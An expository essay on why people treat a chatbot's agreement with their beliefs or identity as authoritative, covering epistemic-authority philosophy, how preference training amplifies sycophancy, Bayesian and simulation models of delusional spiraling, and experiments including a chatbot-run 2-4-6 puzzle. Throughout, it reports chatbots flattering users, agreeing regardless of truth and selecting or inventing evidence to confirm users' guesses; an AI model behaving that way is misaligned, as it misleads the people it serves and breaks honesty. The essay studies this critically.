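# The authority people give an AI when it endorses their beliefs or identity

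## What it means to treat a chatbot's agreement as authoritative

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People ask them for facts and drafts, but also for opinions on personal matters, such as whether a belief is sound, whether a quarrel was the other person's fault, or whether they are the kind of person they think they are. The chatbot often agrees, and some users treat its agreement as a conclusion reached by investigating the question.

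Suppose a 34-year-old woman has half suspected for years that she has ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder). She tells a chatbot that she loses her keys every week, drifts off in meetings and has never kept up a hobby, and that she now believes she has it. The chatbot replies that her account fits ADHD closely and that it makes sense she has felt different all her life. The next day she tells her sister that she has ADHD.

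Her statement is an identity claim, meaning a statement about who or what the speaker is. People also make identity claims about their faith, gender, talents or calling. The reply is an endorsement because it tells her that her self-description is right. If she takes that reply as better grounds for the belief than her own judgement, the chatbot has become an epistemic authority for her on the matter ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). She may well be right about the ADHD, but the chatbot couldn't read her school reports or ask her sister. It had only some general knowledge of the disorder and the few facts she chose to mention.

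### What makes a source an authority

Philosophers disagree about whether an authority must know better or only seem to. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, sets out both versions. On the first, a source is an authority for you on a subject if you believe it is substantially better placed than you to get at the truth. On the second, your belief must also be correct. The first version is the useful one for explaining what people do, since a user who wrongly thinks a chatbot knows better will defer to it (adopt its view because it is the chatbot's view) just as readily as a user who is right.

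Authority in this sense does not require expertise. Jäger borrows the example of a grandmother who is an authority for her grandchild on how fish breathe, though she is not an ichthyologist. So the philosophical dispute over whether machines can be experts does not settle the psychological question of whether people treat them as authorities. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that some AI systems qualify as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they are demonstrably more reliable than people, whereas *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that no AI system can have genuine expertise. Lange's main examples are systems that read medical scans or forecast markets, whose errors can be counted, but nobody has a comparable count for an AI's judgments about whether a stranger has a calling.

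The philosopher Linda Zagzebski offers a stricter standard for whether someone is treating a source as an authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she defends the view that another's belief is authoritative for me when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. On her account, taking someone as an authority also means letting their word replace my own reasons, a thesis called pre-emption, which other philosophers dispute. A review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains one condition, which is that my reason for belief must not depend on the content. If the authority had believed the opposite, I would have had reason to believe the opposite. A practical test is therefore whether the woman would have dropped the idea if the chatbot had answered that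 forgetfulness and drifting attention might as easily come from poor sleep. If she would have shrugged and asked again, she liked the answer she got but was not deferring to the chatbot.

Relying on a tool also differs from treating it as an authority, though the line is harder to draw. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, contrast chatbots with calculators, maps and clocks, which help people with a task without having expertise or judgement of their own. People adjust their trust in such devices by experience. If a coffee machine starts on time only half the mornings, its owner soon stops counting on it. Zagzebski, however, counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, and Lack and colleagues later write that people grant epistemic authority to calculators. Wherever the line is drawn, the difference in feedback remains. The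 owner notices the same morning that the coffee is late, but a person who tells a chatbot "I think I have ADHD" may never find out that it was wrong to agree.

Feeling understood by a chatbot is different from treating it as an authority, since a user may feel that it "gets" them and still think it a poor judge. Lack and colleagues argue that anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing a mind to the machine, makes deference possible but is not enough to produce it. The user must also think the chatbot competent, just as most people would not ask someone to calculate a drug dose merely because that person has a mind. The argument is conceptual, and they offer no experiment of their own to support it, but it explains why studies of warmth and studies of credibility can have different findings.

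### Authority that comes before the agreement, and authority that comes from it

People can treat a chatbot's agreement as authoritative because they already think highly of the chatbot. Lange's medical cases show that this reputation is partly deserved, but people extend it beyond the tasks that earned it. Lack and colleagues call this error a "fallacy of composition", in which people see a system do well at something narrow and infer that it is generally competent. The way chatbots reply also increases trust. Lange points out that AI systems show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that helps people spot an unreliable human expert, and Lack and colleagues cite work in which attaching an explanation to an output raised trust even though the explanation's content was random. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to check the source,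 but this is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, since people also skip links when they don't much care about the answer.

A chatbot can also gain authority because it agrees. Someone who is sure of a belief can test a new adviser by checking whether it gets that belief right, and a chatbot that agrees will pass. Jäger discusses an objection by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that has the same structure. A person whose thinking was formed among white supremacists will use those beliefs to choose authorities, and will sincerely judge those authorities the most likely to be right.

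Agreement from a good authority should make a person more confident. Jäger reports Katherine Dormandy's argument that an authority's belief and one's own independent reason together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief alone. This assumes that the authority's belief is evidence. A doctor's agreement after examining the woman would be evidence, but a chatbot's agreement is not if it would have agreed just as warmly had she written that her sister suspected ADHD and was surely wrong. Jäger also notes that nobody can be an authority over their present self. A user who defers to a reply that only restates their own message comes close to attempting this.

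If a chatbot's authority comes from its prior reputation, its disagreement should move people about as much as its agreement, and those who think most highly of machines should move furthest. If the authority comes from agreement, a chatbot that disagrees should lose credibility and persuade nobody. Both can operate in the same conversation, with each round of agreement raising the chatbot's credibility and so adding weight to the next. The extreme cases are what psychiatrists call AI-associated delusions, which *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) defines as persistent false beliefs that a person and an AI build up together through sustained interaction. Such extremes are rare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found severe potential for distorting a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude.

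### Facts, convictions and identity

How much harm a chatbot can do by wrongly agreeing depends on who can tell that it is wrong. Anyone can check public facts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly names London as the capital of the United Kingdom, then apologises and offers Edinburgh when flatly contradicted. Such complete reversals are uncommon. The 14 models tested replaced their original claim with another in only 1.5% of 32,340 replies to scripted challenges and kept it in 65%. In 85% of replies, though, the models apologised, praised the user or otherwise took the user's side in tone. A user in a hurry may well mistake this courtesy for endorsement.

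Contested religious, political and moral convictions have no agreed answer to check them against. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) presents a scheme for grading chatbot agreement that labels such claims "contested" when the evidence or the experts are divided, and "religious or value-based" when empirical checking would be inappropriate. A chatbot that agrees with a conviction has therefore not made a factual error. But it may tell both a socialist and a libertarian that they see the matter clearly, and each may come away believing that an independent authority has confirmed their view.

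Identity claims are the hardest because the user may be the better authority. Conversation analysts, whose work Alnasser and colleagues draw on, distinguish a speaker's right or access to know something from how certain the speaker sounds. They trace many disagreements to people who sound certain about what is someone else's to know. A chatbot would be doing this if it told the woman she was not really bored in meetings. But her claim has several parts. She knows best how meetings feel, a clinician with diagnostic criteria should judge whether those experiences amount to ADHD, and she decides what the diagnosis would mean for her sense of herself. How much the speaker's word counts varies across identity claims, from nearly everything on gender or faith to rather little on a talent for mathematics. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort unverifiable personal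 claims into "grounded" and "distorted" ones, so that their grader neither penalizes a model for acknowledging someone's experience nor excuses it for confirming a delusion.

Convictions also overlap with identity. "There is one God" is a conviction and "I am a Muslim" is an identity claim, but few believers separate the two. Zagzebski writes that moral and religious beliefs can be central to the self, and that each person has to decide where to hold firm and think, "This belief is part of me". Endorsing such a belief also endorses the person who holds it.

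### How training on approval produces agreement

Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users whether or not they are right. The usual explanation is the way developers train chatbots. They first train a model to predict text, then tune it on examples of good replies. Next, they show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a reward model, a second program that scores any reply by how much people would like it. Finally, they adjust the chatbot towards replies that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

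Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when that final adjustment makes a model more agreeable. In the idealised case, the adjusted model gives reply y to message x with a probability proportional to

π(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)),

where π is the model's probability before the adjustment, r is the reward and β measures how hard the developers push. Agreement with a mistaken user becomes more common exactly when the agreeing replies have, on average, a larger exponential term than the correcting ones. Say that a model agrees half the time and that every agreeing reply scores one point above every correcting reply. With β at 1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7, and agreement rises from 50% to 73%. Had the model agreed only once in a hundred times, it would still agree less than three times in a hundred. The push thus matters most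 where the model had no firm answer to begin with, which is its ordinary situation when a stranger describes a gift or a vocation.

Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Raters might reward agreement because it feels kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, as happens when users press a thumbs-up button.

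In a later study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded three large collections of human preferences and found only a weak preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In the collection with the smallest margin, which sampled raters across five countries, people faced with unsupported claims about the self leaned towards the less agreeable reply. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards, and preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Human approval may still have contributed, because larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the example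 text. Most likely, approval training can amplify a tendency to agree that models largely acquire earlier.

A chatbot with a record of someone's faith or self-image is also more likely to confirm claims it should question. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching user profile directly before the question, inappropriate agreement across 14 models rose by about seven percentage points.

### What the evidence has to answer

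None of this shows that endorsement changes anyone's mind. Users might enjoy it but discount it, as people discount a shop assistant's compliments. We need evidence on whether endorsement raises people's trust in the chatbot, whether it changes their beliefs, and whether the added trust causes the change in belief.

An experiment can find that people who used an agreeable chatbot both trusted it more and became surer of themselves, without showing that the trust made them surer. This causal question is the easiest to skip because the two results appear together. The woman with the lost keys may have grown more certain because the reply listed symptoms she had not thought of, or because she had put a private suspicion into words, and her better opinion of the chatbot may have been a by-product. In that case, a warning that chatbots flatter their users might lower her trust without changing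 her belief.

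## Formal models of learning from a source that agrees

When trust in a chatbot and belief in what it endorses rise together, a mathematical model lets researchers hold one fixed and work out how the other should change. Most such models are Bayesian. A Bayesian reasoner gives each possibility a probability and, when a report arrives, shifts probability towards the possibilities under which that report was more likely. Nobody reasons exactly like this, but a Bayesian reasoner doesn't get tired or want to be flattered, so if agreement still leads her into error, vanity and laziness can't be the whole explanation.

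### Why agreement should raise trust

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, asked how much a scientist should learn from an instrument that may be faulty. In their model, the instrument either always reports the truth or is a "randomizer", which gives a positive reading with some fixed probability whatever the truth is. The scientist doesn't know which she has, so each reading is evidence about both the world and the instrument. The model, which they developed in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, also covers human witnesses.

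Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out its two formulas. Let h be the listener's probability for a claim before the source speaks, r her probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source would affirm the claim anyway. Once the source has affirmed the claim, her new probabilities should be

P(source is reliable) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

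P(claim is true) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a).

Even a reliable source makes mistakes, so assume it is right 90% of the time. Suppose the woman with the lost keys is 70% sure that she has ADHD, and thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be reliable on such matters or no better than a coin toss. A reliable chatbot would agree with her 66% of the time (a 63% chance that she has ADHD and the chatbot is right, plus a 3% chance that she doesn't and it is wrong). A coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Because a reliable chatbot is more likely to agree, agreement raises the chance that the chatbot is reliable from 50% to 57%, and her belief that she has ADHD from 70% to 84%. Disagreement would lower the chance that it is reliable to about 40%, and her belief to 50%.

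A user can sensibly judge the chatbot by her own opinion as long as that opinion is more likely to be right than a guess. Merdes and colleagues cite experiments in which lay people did something similar in simple scenarios.

The same reply can lower someone else's trust. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* shows that, if a reliable source is always right, agreement raises trust only when the listener already thought the claim more probable than a, the chance that an unreliable source would have affirmed it. If the woman's sister puts the diagnosis at 30%, the chatbot's "yes" should lower her estimate of its reliability to about 40%. Her belief in the diagnosis should still rise to 50%, because even a doubtful source might be right.

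A coin toss is a poor model of a sycophantic chatbot, because the chatbot's unreliable answers lean towards the user's own view. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau says one limitation of Bovens and Hartmann's model is that it treats unreliable sources as randomizers. Suppose instead that the woman thinks the chatbot either is 90% accurate or always agrees with her. The table compares her conclusions under this assumption with those from the coin toss.

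| If the chatbot is not reliable, it is | Belief after it agrees | Chance it is reliable after it agrees | Belief after it disagrees | Chance it is reliable after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a coin toss | 84% | 57% | 50% | 40% |
| a flatterer that always agrees | 80% | 40% | 21% | 100% |

If the chatbot might be a flatterer, its agreement lowers her trust in it but still strengthens her belief. Her trust falls because a flatterer always agrees, so agreement makes it more likely that she is talking to one. Her belief rises almost as far as before because the chatbot may be honest, and an honest "yes" is evidence. Her belief would stay at 70% only if she knew that the chatbot always agrees. A warning about flattery could therefore lower trust and leave most of the effect on belief in place, even among people who reason perfectly. Disagreement becomes far more informative, because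 a flatterer would never disagree.

The difference grows if she asks again. If an unreliable chatbot answers at random, five agreements in a row raise her confidence in her belief to 98% and the probability that the chatbot is reliable to 93%. If an unreliable chatbot always agrees, her confidence peaks at about 81% after the second agreement and falls to 76% by the tenth, when she gives the chatbot only a 20% chance of being reliable. These figures assume that a reliable chatbot's errors are independent from one answer to the next. A real chatbot is likely to repeat its mistakes, so she should learn even less by asking again.

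Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive report can lower belief in a hypothesis it appears to support. Say a doctor uses one doubtful testing device to look for two separate signs of a disease. Each sign appears in 30% of people with the disease and 10% of people without it. The device has an even chance of being reliable, and if it is faulty it reads positive 90% of the time. Starting from even odds, the first positive reading raises the probability of disease to 54.5%, but the second lowers it to 52.3%, because two positive readings for uncommon signs suggest that the device reads positive regardless of the patient's condition. A user who received the same enthusiastic answer about her novel, her business plan and her physics theory could similarly conclude that the AI praises everything, but only if she had considered that it might be flattering her.

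### When nobody can check the answers

Merdes and colleagues study cases in which a listener can judge a source only against what she already thinks, because she never learns the outcome, as she would with a pregnancy test. They simulated listeners who received ten reports from one source and revised both their belief and their trust after each, and compared them with a listener whose trust stayed at about two thirds. When listeners began undecided about the claim, revising trust made them hardly more accurate than keeping it fixed. If they also began by mildly trusting the source, they couldn't discover that it was systematically wrong, because consistent false reports looked the same to them as consistent true ones. Merdes and colleagues conclude that trusting sources because they agree with us seems rational in the abstract but doesn't solve the problem of finding out whom to trust.

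Revising trust one reply at a time also makes the order of the replies matter. Each reply changes how much weight the next one gets, so two people who receive the same replies in different orders can end up with different beliefs. A reasoner could avoid this by remembering every reply and recalculating from the beginning each time, but Merdes and colleagues note that this is unrealistic for people.

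Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006), in *Media Bias and Reputation*, modelled news firms whose customers can't directly observe quality, so they judge it by how well the reports fit their expectations. The firms respond by slanting their reports towards what customers already believe, and this can happen even when it makes everyone in the market worse off, including customers. In the model, firms slant less where customers get independent evidence of the truth. If chatbot developers face a similar incentive, agreement should be most profitable on questions such as whether someone has a spiritual calling, where independent evidence is rarely available.

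People who hear the same things can then move further apart because they trust the sources differently. In an example from Henderson and Gebharter, Alice is 75% sure of a claim and Bob is 25% sure. One source affirms the claim and another denies it. Alice gives the affirming source a 60% chance of being reliable and the denying source 40%, and Bob reverses these figures. With the example's other settings, Alice's belief rises to about 87% and Bob's falls to about 20%, though neither has dismissed evidence for being unwelcome. If the woman already trusts the chatbot more than her sister, a disagreement between them may leave her surer of her belief than before. But each source in the example gives only one report, so it can't show how trust develops over a long conversation.

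### Simulating a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated whole conversations between a user and a chatbot. The user starts out giving a 50% chance to each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer in the simulation is yes. Each round of conversation has four steps.

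1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random in proportion to her current belief, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has a 60% chance of saying so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence, rather like two headlines from the day's news. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With a probability called the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion that the user has just stated, even if that means inventing it. Otherwise it picks one of its two items at random and reports it truthfully.
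4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, in line with how she thinks the chatbot chooses what to report.

A "naïve" user thinks the chatbot is always impartial. Each reply that favours one side therefore multiplies her odds on that side by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each reply against it divides them by 1.5. If she starts at even odds, twelve more replies for one side than for the other bring her odds on that side to about 130 to 1, a probability above 99%.

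The chatbot backs whatever she said last, so it doesn't steer her towards either answer. The spiral arises because her belief affects what she says next. If the first two replies happen to suggest that vaccines are dangerous, her belief in the danger rises from 50% to 69%. She is then more likely to voice that fear in the next round, and a sycophantic chatbot will support it further. Other simulated users happen to get early replies that suggest vaccines are safe, and they become certain of the truth.

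Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten points. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer, which they call a catastrophic delusional spiral. With an impartial chatbot this almost never happened, and under the model's rules the chance is below 0.8%. A sycophancy rate of only 10% raised the figure significantly. At 100% it reached one half, because the chatbot's replies then carry no information about the truth and chance alone decides which answer the user comes to believe. Treating the user's odds as a random walk gives spirals in about 31% of conversations at a sycophancy rate of 50%, and about 40% at a rate of 70%.

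That range matters because Chandra and colleagues take 50–70% as a rough estimate for leading models, based on a benchmark by Fanous and colleagues. The estimate depends heavily on what counts as sycophancy. The same benchmark found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 15%. Neither figure quite measures how often a chatbot chooses its evidence to please the user, which is the rate the simulation uses.

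Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, to check that sycophancy caused the spirals, rather than falsehood in general. The random chatbot caused some spirals too, but with naïve users the sycophantic one caused significantly more at every rate above zero.

The first of two remedies they tested was to forbid the chatbot from inventing items. A truthful sycophant can only choose which of its two real items to mention, and if both contradict the user, it must still report one. By the random-walk calculation, a truthful chatbot that flatters at every opportunity leads about 15% of naïve users into a spiral, compared with 50% for one that can invent. The 15% rate is still roughly twenty times that of an impartial chatbot, even though the user hears no false statements. Fact-checking each reply would not protect her, because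 the problem is what the chatbot leaves out.

The other remedy was to tell the user about sycophancy. This "informed" user knows how a sycophantic chatbot works but not how often this one is sycophantic. She starts by treating every rate as equally likely and revises her estimate as the conversation continues. If the replies keep matching what she has just said, she concludes that the chatbot is sycophantic and gives its evidence less weight, so her belief stays near 50%. Spirals became much rarer at every rate. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot at sycophancy rates from 10% to 50%, and declined from 60% upwards, where sycophancy is easy to spot. With both remedies, spirals increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly above the baseline from 20%. A sycophantic chatbot that told the truth misled informed users more often than one that lied,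 and Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective truths leave fewer statistical traces.

The alarming rates are for the naïve user, who reasons perfectly from a false premise; the remaining risk to the informed user is small. If her assumptions about the source are correct, Ville's inequality, a general theorem in probability, implies that she can reach 99% confidence in the wrong answer in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter when so many people are exposed, and cite a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a fair point about public health, but it doesn't make the individual informed user very vulnerable.

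The naïve user trusts the chatbot completely from the first round and never reconsiders, while the informed user trusts it less as it keeps agreeing. Since agreement doesn't increase either user's trust, the model shows that agreement can produce certainty without giving the chatbot more authority. It can't show how a chatbot gains authority over someone who begins unsure of it.

The simulated chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' model passes on evidence and lets the user draw her own conclusion. It never says "you're right". Merdes and colleagues describe the same distinction with a doctor, who may tell a patient that she has a disease or may report that her blood test shows a raised marker. A chatbot that lists symptoms of ADHD is like the doctor reporting the blood test, while one that says "you clearly have ADHD" gives the diagnosis. Real conversations mix the two, and Chandra and colleagues'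 results apply most directly to listing symptoms.

The Decoder's headline, *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, overstates the result, which comes from simulations. Chandra and colleagues call their settings arbitrary but plausible, and report that other settings changed the overall rates but not the pattern. A larger limitation is that the simulated user has no other source of information, such as a sister, doctor or newspaper, and keeps talking for all 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that real cases often involve spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from other people, which the model leaves out. A real user who withdrew would be more like the simulated one, because she would lose contact with people who might have corrected her.

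A later model adds outside evidence. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, object that earlier work, including Chandra and colleagues', explains the tipping into delusion only by heuristic arguments and case studies. They describe belief with an equation from physics. For a user with no initial leaning, it is

dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H,

where H is the logarithm of the odds on the false claim, so that zero means undecided. The second term pulls the user back towards indecision, with a strength set by r. The first pushes her further in whichever direction she already leans. Its strength, a, is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes her and how much she enjoys the flattery. If a is below 2r, her belief drifts back to undecided. Above that threshold, indecision becomes unstable and she settles on one side or the other. With r at 0.5 and a at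 2, for example, she ends up about 90% sure of either the true claim or the false one.

The parameter a is a product, so a user who is immune to flattery breaks the loop even if the chatbot echoes everything she says. Strong, genuine outside evidence can also move a user who has settled on a false belief back to the truth, although a chatbot that picks its facts to suit her will counteract this. Ghosh and colleagues also suggest testing a chatbot by opening several separate conversations from near-indecision, leaning slightly one way in some and the other way in the rest, and checking whether it produces conflicting evidence to match. However, they did not fit the equation to data from real users, so the threshold remains a feature of the mathematics, and nobody can yet say which side of it a given person is on.

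### Evidence drawn from the user's own guess

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) presents a proof and an experiment with people. In the proof, a user has seen initial evidence d₀ and assigns a probability p(h | d₀) to each hypothesis h. She picks one hypothesis, h\*, according to those probabilities and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore her guess and reply with examples drawn from the world, and she would approach the truth as these accumulated. A sycophantic chatbot draws its example, d₁, from those expected if h\* were true. She treats d₁ as independent evidence and updates her probabilities as usual.

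Batista and Griffiths average her new belief over all the guesses she might have made and all the examples she might have received:

average new belief in h = Σ(d₁) [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ(h′) p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × Σ(h\*) p(d₁ | h\*) p(h\* | d₀) = p(h | d₀).

The sum over guesses h\* equals the denominator, so the two cancel and the rest adds up to her original belief, which means that on average she learns nothing from the conversation.

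Each user, however, sees example after example that fits her guess and grows more confident in it. Suppose 100 users are each 70% sure of the same claim, and in every round each states a guess picked at random in proportion to her current belief. If they continue long enough, about 70 will become certain that the claim is true and about 30 that it is false, whether or not the claim is true. Their average belief hasn't moved, but they have almost no doubt left. Sycophancy in this model stops people from learning rather than pushing them towards falsehood, so their starting beliefs and the luck of their early guesses determine who ends up right.

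The proof depends on the user assuming that the examples come from the world. If she knew that the chatbot had built them around her guess, she would learn nothing from them and stay at 70%. She has little reason to suspect this, because the examples taken together look exactly as she would expect honest ones to. She could detect it only if she thought to check whether the examples matched what she had just said.

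### The 2-4-6 experiment

To see whether people behave like this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Most guessed something like "even numbers going up by two" and proposed triples that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12. Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", so these triples fitted it too and seemed to confirm a guess that was too narrow.

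In the new version, the rule was "all three numbers must be even", and a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat, supplied the triples. Batista and Griffiths recruited 557 people online. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. Everyone began with 2-4-6, and the chatbot was then set up differently for each of five groups. In the confirming group, it was told to offer triples that fitted the participant's guess, and in the disconfirming group, triples that broke the guess but obeyed the rule. The random group received even numbers from a prepared list, whatever they had guessed. In the agreeable group, the chatbot was told to praise the participant's thinking but not which numbers to choose. The default group used GPT-5.1 with instructions only to run the game.

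| Group | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | not given in the main comparisons |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as those who used the default chatbot. About 70% of the random-triples group still failed, but their confidence had fallen sharply, so most at least knew they hadn't found the rule. In the default group, 94% failed and confidence rose.

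The results for confidence support the proof well. Among people who never found the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points in the confirming group and fell by 15.8 in the disconfirming group. The results for discovery are weaker. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that the confirming group would find the rule less often than the disconfirming group, but the difference of 5.7 points was not statistically significant. The default group did worse than the disconfirming group by a narrow margin (p = 0.043 on a one-sided test), and the striking comparison with random triples was exploratory, not one of their listed predictions. Disproving someone's current guess may also help them less than it seems to. For example, the triple 2-8-14 rules out "going up by two" but still fits "even numbers in equal steps".

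Batista and Griffiths also report that the default chatbot was statistically equivalent to the one instructed to confirm. For discovery, however, they counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as equivalent, which is a loose standard when the default group's discovery rate was only 5.9%. Uneven dropout is another weakness, since 16.1% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group. But the gap in discovery between the random and default groups is too wide for dropout to explain.

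Praise seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Users of the agreeable chatbot, which was designed to flatter them, found the rule somewhat more often than users of the default one. The confirming chatbot did not need to say anything false, since its instructions required every triple to obey the true rule. Its triples misled people because they also fitted the narrower rule each person had in mind. The experiment shows false confidence from selected evidence, but it reports no measure of how far participants trusted the chatbot or regarded it as an authority.

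The puzzle took about five minutes and concerned even numbers, in which participants had no personal stake. Batista and Griffiths say they don't know whether the same mechanism operates on deep-seated political or social beliefs. People hold those beliefs more firmly, which might make them harder to shift, but the effect could be stronger there because developers tune chatbots heavily to avoid giving offence on such subjects.

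## Experiments on credible sources, flattery and machine advice

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists measured what people think of a source and how far it changes their minds. Explanations of why people believe a chatbot that agrees with them draw on this work, but most of it dealt with sources that gave news or advice. Few of the experiments had a source tell people they were already right, so each finding needs checking before anyone applies it to endorsement.

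### How much a credible name adds

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, asked Yale students to read short articles on four disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. They kept the text the same and changed the source named at the end. Some students read that the submarine article came from the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class had rated trustworthy. Others read that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% trusted.

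The students had given their opinions five days earlier, in what looked like an unrelated survey, and gave them again straight after reading. Among the 61 who attended every session, a net 23.0% of opinions moved towards the article when the source was credible and 6.6% when it was not. Students learned as many facts from either kind of source, so credibility seems to have affected whether they accepted the material rather than whether they learned it. The effect varied by topic. On submarines, 36% of opinions moved towards the article when it was attributed to Oppenheimer and none when it was attributed to *Pravda*, but on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist was slightly more persuasive than *Fortune* magazine.

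Four weeks later, agreement with the credible sources had dropped by 10.7 percentage points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, which left the two almost level. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered some of the arguments but no longer connected them with the people who had made them. Similarly, the woman who thinks she has ADHD might discount the chatbot's reply today because she knows that chatbots flatter, but a month later she might remember the symptoms it listed and forget why she doubted them. The experiment had only 61 students, so it is limited evidence for that prediction.

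Hovland and Weiss also acknowledge that they had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the message more persuasive or *Pravda*'s made it less so.

### Judging a source by whether it agrees

The same students judged whether each article was fair. When the source was credible, 78% of those who already held the article's view called it fair, compared with 58% of those who disagreed or had no opinion. For distrusted sources, the figures were 61% and 52%. Agreement therefore led students to judge the article more favorably, but average ratings of the sources didn't change significantly. Those averages could hide a rise among students who agreed with the article and a fall among those who didn't.

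Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, studied how people decide who counts as an expert. They described fictional scientists with excellent credentials to a large sample of Americans and varied whether each scientist rated a risk, such as climate change, as high or low. People were much more likely to call the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when the conclusion suited their own cultural outlook. As the formal models showed, this can be rational, because someone with good grounds for a belief can reasonably trust a source less when it contradicts that belief.

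That defence is harder to make for the participants in *Epistemic spillovers* (Marks, Copland and colleagues, 2019). They sorted coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps", and said whether they agreed with political statements, such as one on lowering the voting age. After each answer, they saw the response of one of four sources, which were computer programs presented as other people. Two of the sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on only 20%. In each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, which is no better than guessing. On the shapes, participants also saw whether the source had been correct.

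Participants then rated how good each source was at identifying blaps. In another 120 rounds, they judged new shapes and chose which of two sources' answers to see. They expected a performance-based bonus, so they had a reason to pick the source that knew more about shapes.

| Source | Rated skill at shapes (0–100) | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Politically similar, 80% accurate | 75 | 33% |
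| Politically similar, 50% accurate | 69 | 30% |
| Politically different, 80% accurate | 63 | 24% |
| Politically different, 50% accurate | 56 | 13% |

People rated a like-minded source who was guessing higher than an accurate source who disagreed with them, and chose to hear from the like-minded source more often. Accuracy mattered a good deal when they chose between two sources who disagreed with them, but their preference for the accurate source was small and not statistically significant when both were like-minded. Answers from like-minded sources also influenced participants more, and Marks and colleagues found the same pattern in a second sample.

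Something similar would have to happen for a chatbot to gain authority by agreeing. A user who is told that her politics are sound might come to trust the same chatbot about her symptoms. But participants saw only 20 of each source's answers about shapes before rating it, which is limited evidence of skill. Marks and colleagues also analysed only the 97 people, out of 154, who could reliably say which sources were more like them. The result therefore applies to people who have noticed the agreement, though few users would miss it when a chatbot says "you're absolutely right".

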